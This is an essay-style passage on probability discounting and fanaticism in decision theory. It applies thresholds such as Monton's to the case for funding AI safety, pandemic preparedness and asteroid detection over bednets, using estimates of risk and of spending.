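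Infinite prizes are a further problem for fanatics. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good beats a certain good, the same chance of an infinite good must beat it too. Barrett argues that fanatics should therefore spend their time chasing tiny probabilities of infinite value, since nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible. He thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if these possibilities cancelled out exactly in every case, as fanatics may hope. Monton's rule avoids this obsession, at least when the chance of an infinite prize is below the threshold.

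Some philosophers look for a rule that avoids both sets of problems. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes relying on stochastic dominance, which favors one option over another only if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Tarsney argues that, for people who are uncertain enough about how good their options are, this rule supports most of expected utility theory's plausible advice while avoiding most of its paradoxes.

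### Small probabilities and small differences

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to fanatical choices of its own or to cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with context does not avoid this dilemma.

Tail Discounting gives fanatical advice when the large outcomes are not unlikely. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, considers a project that would very slightly lower a 50% risk of extinction. Neither extinction nor survival is in the tails that Tail Discounting ignores, so the rule gives the reduction as much weight as ordinary expected value does. Kosonen finds a similar problem in the mugging. If Pascal already has a reasonable chance of a thousand quadrillion happy days in heaven, that outcome is no longer in the tail, so the rule does not ignore the mugger's offer.

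In these cases, the small number is the difference in probability between two options. Tarsney thinks most real decisions of this kind, including whether to vote, have the same structure. Greaves and MacAskill's 1-in-100,000 estimate for AI spending is also the difference between a 0.1% risk and a 0.099% risk. To rule out such projects on principle, a discounter has to ignore small differences in probability as well as unlikely outcomes.

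Tarsney describes a rule that does this, called Quantile Discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes of each option from worst to best and compares the options at every percentile. An option that is better over a large enough range of percentiles beats one that is better over only a very narrow range, whatever the size of the advantages. Under this rule, a guaranteed benefit is always better than a sufficiently small reduction in extinction risk.

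Quantile Discounting leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose it ignores differences that affect at most 1% of the possibilities, and there are 100 equally likely states, in each of which 101 people survive. An agent who follows the rule is offered a trade that saves one more person in every state but loses 101 people in the first state. The agent accepts, because the loss affects only 1% of the possibilities. The agent then accepts the same trade for each of the other states in turn. After 100 trades, each state has gained 100 people and lost 101, so exactly 100 people survive whatever happens. The agent has approved every trade but ended up with a certainly worse option than the original.

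Tarsney proves that this problem affects every view that always ranks some guaranteed improvement above any sufficiently small shift in probability. The proof assumes only that preferences do not go in circles, that a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, and that every outcome could be better. Tarsney grants that allowing circular preferences would be less damaging if the cycles were very long. With a threshold of 10^-15, a cycle needs at least 10^15 steps, more than anyone could work through in a lifetime.

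The proof also applies to people who avoid fanaticism by bounding utility. If extinction is unlikely and the future will probably be very good, saving one more life adds almost nothing to a world already near the bound. A small reduction in extinction risk may then look better than saving that life for certain.

Tarsney recommends a middle position to people who dislike fanaticism. It allows them to have no settled preference between a certain benefit and a tiny shift in probability towards an enormous one. They can keep choosing the certain benefit if they remember their earlier choices and stop before completing a cycle. On this view, someone can rationally choose bednets over work on extinction risk, but cannot say that rationality requires everyone else to do the same.

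### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Some defenders of discounting appeal to the poor quality of our evidence. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as the chance of fifty tails in a row, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. The epistemic defence applies only to the credences. Our evidence about whether a mugger has magical powers is too coarse to tell us whether our credence should be one in a trillion or one in a quintillion, so we may round it down to zero.

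Discounting small probabilities because the evidence for them is weak makes more sense in Pascal's mugging than in the St. Petersburg game, where everyone knows the odds. It also changes which longtermist projects look doubtful. There is good evidence on how often large asteroids strike, so that part of the asteroid estimate is hard to dismiss, however small it is. The AI estimate is far larger but relies on personal judgment, so it would be easier to dismiss on these grounds.

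Rethink Priorities acknowledges several objections, including that any threshold is arbitrary and that the principles of good decision-making are unlikely to change suddenly at a particular probability. It is also unclear why coarse evidence should favor a probability of zero. If someone gives equal weight to probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a quintillion, the average is about one in two trillion, which is a thousand times Monton's threshold.

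## What discounting implies for AI safety funding

A donor who ignores probabilities below some threshold can apply that threshold to the chance that an AI catastrophe happens, the chance that humanity has a vast future, or the chance that the donor's own gift decides whether the catastrophe happens (the difference-making probability). In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) considers an argument against longtermism based on each of these probabilities and rejects all three arguments.

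### The chance of a catastrophe

None of the probability thresholds that Buffon, Condorcet and Monton proposed is high enough to justify planning as if an existential catastrophe from AI won't happen. Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious estimate of the risk is 0.1%, ten times the highest of the three thresholds, Buffon's 1 in 10,000.

Many estimates are higher still. Kosonen cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The survey used four versions of the question, and according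 to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

Asteroids are different because the chance that one causes extinction this century, about 1 in 15 billion, is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, though far above Monton's.

Tail Discounting may still take extinction into account even if extinction is very unlikely. Kosonen thinks there is an appreciable chance of a future better than extinction and of one worse than it, such as a future in which the suffering of people and animals outweighs everything good. Extinction would therefore be in neither the best nor the worst tail of possible outcomes.

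### The size of the future

Suppose we ignore the possibility that people settle space or create digital minds. Will there still be enough future people for longtermism to be true? Kosonen works out how many a donor with $10,000 would need. Spent on bednets, the money saves 2.5 lives. Given to AI safety, it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten billion, or 10^-10, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. To save more than 2.5 future lives in expectation, the gift therefore requires an expected future population of more than:

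2.5 / 10^-10 = 25 billion

The table gives the corresponding figures for all three projects. The last column assumes a constant population of 11 billion people who each live for 80 years.

| Use of $10,000 | Future people needed to beat bednets | Expected lifespan of humanity needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic preparedness | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

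Kosonen cites an estimate, based on natural extinction risks, that humanity can expect to last at least 87,000 more years. That would mean about 12 trillion future people, almost 500 times as many as the case for funding AI safety requires but only a tenth of what the case for pandemic preparedness requires. If humanity lasted another million years, about the average for a hominin species, there would be 140 trillion future people, just enough for pandemic preparedness. The case for asteroid detection requires humanity to survive for more than half of the billion years or so that the Earth will remain habitable.

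The 87,000-year estimate leaves out AI and every other risk that people create, so it is generous when used to judge a gift meant to reduce one of those risks. The 265-year requirement is easier to defend. Humanity's expected lifespan is at least 265 years if the risk of extinction is no more than 0.38% per year, or about 31% per century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for all existential catastrophes is equivalent to only about 0.18% per year. Ignoring everything after the first 2,000 years lowers the expected lifespan only from 265 years to 264, so the calculation doesn't depend on a small chance of surviving for millions of years.

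Thorstad's doubts about the value of the future apply here too. *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, and we can reduce the risk only in our own century. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

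Thorstad also considers a model in which the value of each century grows steadily. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50 times the present century's value if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only half the present century's value if the risk is 20%.

In the simple model with a 20% risk per century, Kosonen's donor saves 5.5 future lives by giving to AI safety, still about twice as many as bednets save. Even without probability discounting, the comparison is now close enough to depend on Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes. If it prevents less than about 0.45%, bednets save more lives.

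Kosonen also agrees with Greaves and MacAskill that there is no known physical obstacle to space settlement or digital minds. Including these possibilities makes the expected number of future people much larger.

### The chance that one gift matters

In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls the remaining argument the strongest of the three. Even if the risk is high and the future is vast, one donor is very unlikely to affect whether a catastrophe happens, so perhaps the donor should ignore the chance of making that difference and buy bednets instead.

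A rule that ignores only unlikely outcomes does not support this conclusion, because the $10,000 gift lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.09999999%, and both probabilities are far above every proposed threshold. To dismiss the gift, the donor has to compare the options in each possible state of the world:

| State of the world | Probability | If the donor gives | If the donor does nothing |
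|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the donor does can prevent a catastrophe | about 0.1% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| The gift decides | 10^-10 | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| There is no catastrophe in any case | about 99.9% | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If the donor's threshold is above 10^-10, they ignore the middle row. The gift makes no difference in the other two rows, so bednets are the better choice.

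With Monton's threshold of 5 × 10^-16, though, the middle row counts. Only the asteroid gift falls below his threshold:

| Use of $10,000 | Chance that the gift decides | Compared with Monton's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10^-10 | 200,000 times larger |
| Pandemic preparedness | 2 × 10^-14 | 40 times larger |
| Asteroid detection | 3 × 10^-17 | about 17 times smaller |

A gift of about $170,000 to asteroid work would reach Monton's threshold of 1 in 2,000 trillion. Earlier asteroid work was much more cost-effective because astronomers had not yet found most of the large asteroids. Kosonen cites an estimate that every $100 spent on NASA's Spaceguard Survey lowered the risk of extinction by at least that much.

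If the effect of a gift is proportional to its size, an AI safety gift reaches Monton's threshold at 5 cents, Condorcet's at about $690 million and Buffon's at $10 billion. Almost any donor can therefore meet Monton's threshold, but almost none can meet the other two. Proportionality is doubtful at both extremes, because five cents can't buy any useful research by itself and the tenth billion dollars would probably go to weaker projects than the first.

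Monton's threshold often makes no difference to the decision even when it excludes a gift. If a $10,000 gift has less than a 5 × 10^-16 chance of preventing extinction, it can do more expected good than bednets only if the expected future population exceeds 5,000 trillion. With 12 trillion or even 140 trillion future people, someone who maximizes expected value would prefer bednets without any discounting.

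In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) warns that it would be naive to prioritize reducing existential risk over everything else if the chance of preventing extinction were only one in a quadrillion. Monton's rule would still allow this, because that probability is twice his threshold.

Comparing options state by state brings back two earlier problems: the result depends on how finely the donor divides up the possibilities, and preferences can be cyclic. The donor can avoid the cycles by comparing all the options at once, but Kosonen shows that this causes a different problem. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, the threshold is an unrealistic 2%, and a donor has three options:

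- **Bednets** save two lives and leave the risk at 5%.
- **Pure AI safety** lowers the risk to 3%.
- **Mixed AI safety** lowers the risk to 4% and saves one life.

If the only options are bednets and pure AI safety, the donor picks pure AI safety, because a two-point reduction in risk is just large enough to count.

If mixed AI safety is also available, the comparison splits those two points into two states of one point each, because mixed AI safety prevents a catastrophe in only one of them. The donor ignores both states, so adding a second AI safety project to the list leads the donor to switch from AI safety to bednets.

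### Acting as a group

Kosonen's more general reply is that when many people ignore small chances, they can together fail to prevent a disaster. In the example, an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defense systems each have a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, and if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. Firing has a small cost, so operators who ignore the tiny chance don't fire, and the asteroid kills them all.

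To avoid this, discounters can ask whether everyone together has a reasonable chance of making a difference. Monton already takes a similar view of one person's repeated choices. Our donor's $10,000 then counts as part of a much larger sum, such as the $1 billion that lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 on Greaves and MacAskill's figures.

Kosonen presents discounters with a dilemma. If they consider the group, they can't dismiss gifts to AI safety. If they don't, they have to let the asteroid hit, which makes their theory implausible. Kosonen concludes that discounting does not undermine longtermism in either case.

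Paying Pascal's mugger doesn't become reasonable when we consider everyone who pays as a group. However many people pay, the chance that any of them gets the reward stays tiny, because they all depend on the mugger having magical powers. AI safety donations partly share this feature, since more money won't help if the methods it funds can't work. The donors' combined chance of success is therefore no higher than the chance that at least some of those methods work.

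The reply also depends on the threshold. Someone who uses Buffon's could accept Kosonen's point about groups and still ignore the whole $1 billion.

Kosonen acknowledges that it is hard to say who belongs to the group. If it includes only people working on a shared project, the asteroid problem can return between separate projects. If it includes everyone who faces a choice with a small chance of success, discounters may hardly ever ignore anything, and what they should do may depend on people in distant galaxies. Discounters also can't know how many such people there are. It is also unclear whether the others must actually contribute or only be able to.

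It is also unclear why donors should care about the group's chance of success when they control only their own money. Kosonen mentions that people may have duties as members of a group, or may have reason to follow the rule that would produce the best results if everyone accepted it. Another possible reason comes from evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world. On this theory, giving may be worthwhile partly because it is evidence that similar donors will give too, though this reason is weak if other donors think very differently. Kosonen does not defend any of these views in detail, because the dilemma is meant to hold whether or not any of them is correct.

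A committed discounter could accept the bad result in the asteroid case, as they accept the rule's other drawbacks. But the problem extends beyond longtermism. Kokotajlo finds it hard to identify a view that undermines mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining ordinary behavior such as voting, fastening a seat belt or building safer nuclear reactors.

### Newer figures for risk and spending

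Kosonen's calculations use Greaves and MacAskill's figures from 2021. Since then, estimates of AI risk have changed less than spending has. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was the same as in the earlier survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent estimates. In May and June 2026, the institute's researchers asked experts how likely it was that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. Most people could survive such a catastrophe, so these are not estimates of extinction risk. If one in twenty of the catastrophes in the slow scenario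 led to extinction, the extinction risk would be 0.1%, the same as Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure.

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The figures for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though these totals include some double counting. The $1 billion in Greaves and MacAskill's example is now less than philanthropists expect to give in a single year.

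The next table shows how the results change if the risk is 5% instead of 0.1% and $1 billion still prevents 1% of catastrophes.

| | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a $10,000 gift decides | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 million |
| Future people needed to beat bednets | 25 billion | 500 million |
| Gift that reaches Monton's threshold | 5 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Gift that reaches Condorcet's threshold | $690 million | $14 million |
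| Gift that reaches Buffon's threshold | $10 billion | $200 million |

The higher risk doesn't change the conclusion for someone giving $10,000, whose gift is above Monton's threshold and below the other two in both columns. It matters more for large funders. The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 exceeds Condorcet's threshold in both columns, but exceeds Buffon's only if the risk is 5%. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution, exceeds Condorcet's threshold only at the higher risk and is below Buffon's at either risk.

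The assumption that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes is a guess, and an extra $10,000 may achieve less now that the field has much more money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Still, if the risk is 5%, the $10,000 gift falls below Monton's threshold only if $1 billion prevents less than a billionth of the risk. Thorstad's objection is more serious at this level of risk, unless the risk falls in later centuries.

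### Counting only people alive now

Kosonen points out that reducing existential risk also helps people alive today, so it may be the right thing to do even if longtermism is false. With about 8 billion people alive, a $10,000 donation with a 10^-10 chance of preventing extinction saves 0.8 present lives in expectation, fewer than the 2.5 it would save if spent on bednets. But if the risk from AI is 5%, the same donation to AI safety saves 40. The two donations save the same number of lives at a risk of about 0.3%. A donor who accepts the researchers' median of 5% may therefore prefer AI safety even if they give no weight to future generations.

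This calculation is too favorable to AI safety in some ways. A catastrophe late in the century would come after many people alive today had died, and a permanent loss of human control might not kill everyone. Based on the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates, the gift would save about 1.6 lives in the slow scenario and 8 in the rapid one if each catastrophe killed just 10% of people.

Governments usually compare safety spending with what their own citizens would pay to avoid a risk, rather than with spending on bednets. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

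In Jones's main example, AI poses a one-time extinction risk of 1% at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is only 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. In most of Jones's cases, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even with no weight on future generations. The main exceptions combine a low risk with ineffective spending.

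Jones's main example implies that spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade would lower the risk by about 1 in 3,000. That reduction is above even Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three, so none of them gives a government reason to ignore it.

Jones reaches this result despite assuming that the money achieves much less than Greaves and MacAskill suppose. In the main example, the first $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the risk, rather than 1%. At that rate, a $10,000 gift would save about 0.01 present lives, far fewer than the same gift would save through bednets. Jones's argument therefore supports government spending to protect a country's own citizens, but it doesn't show that a donor should switch from bednets to AI safety.

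Shulman and Thornley, in their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, also use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify reducing existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today.
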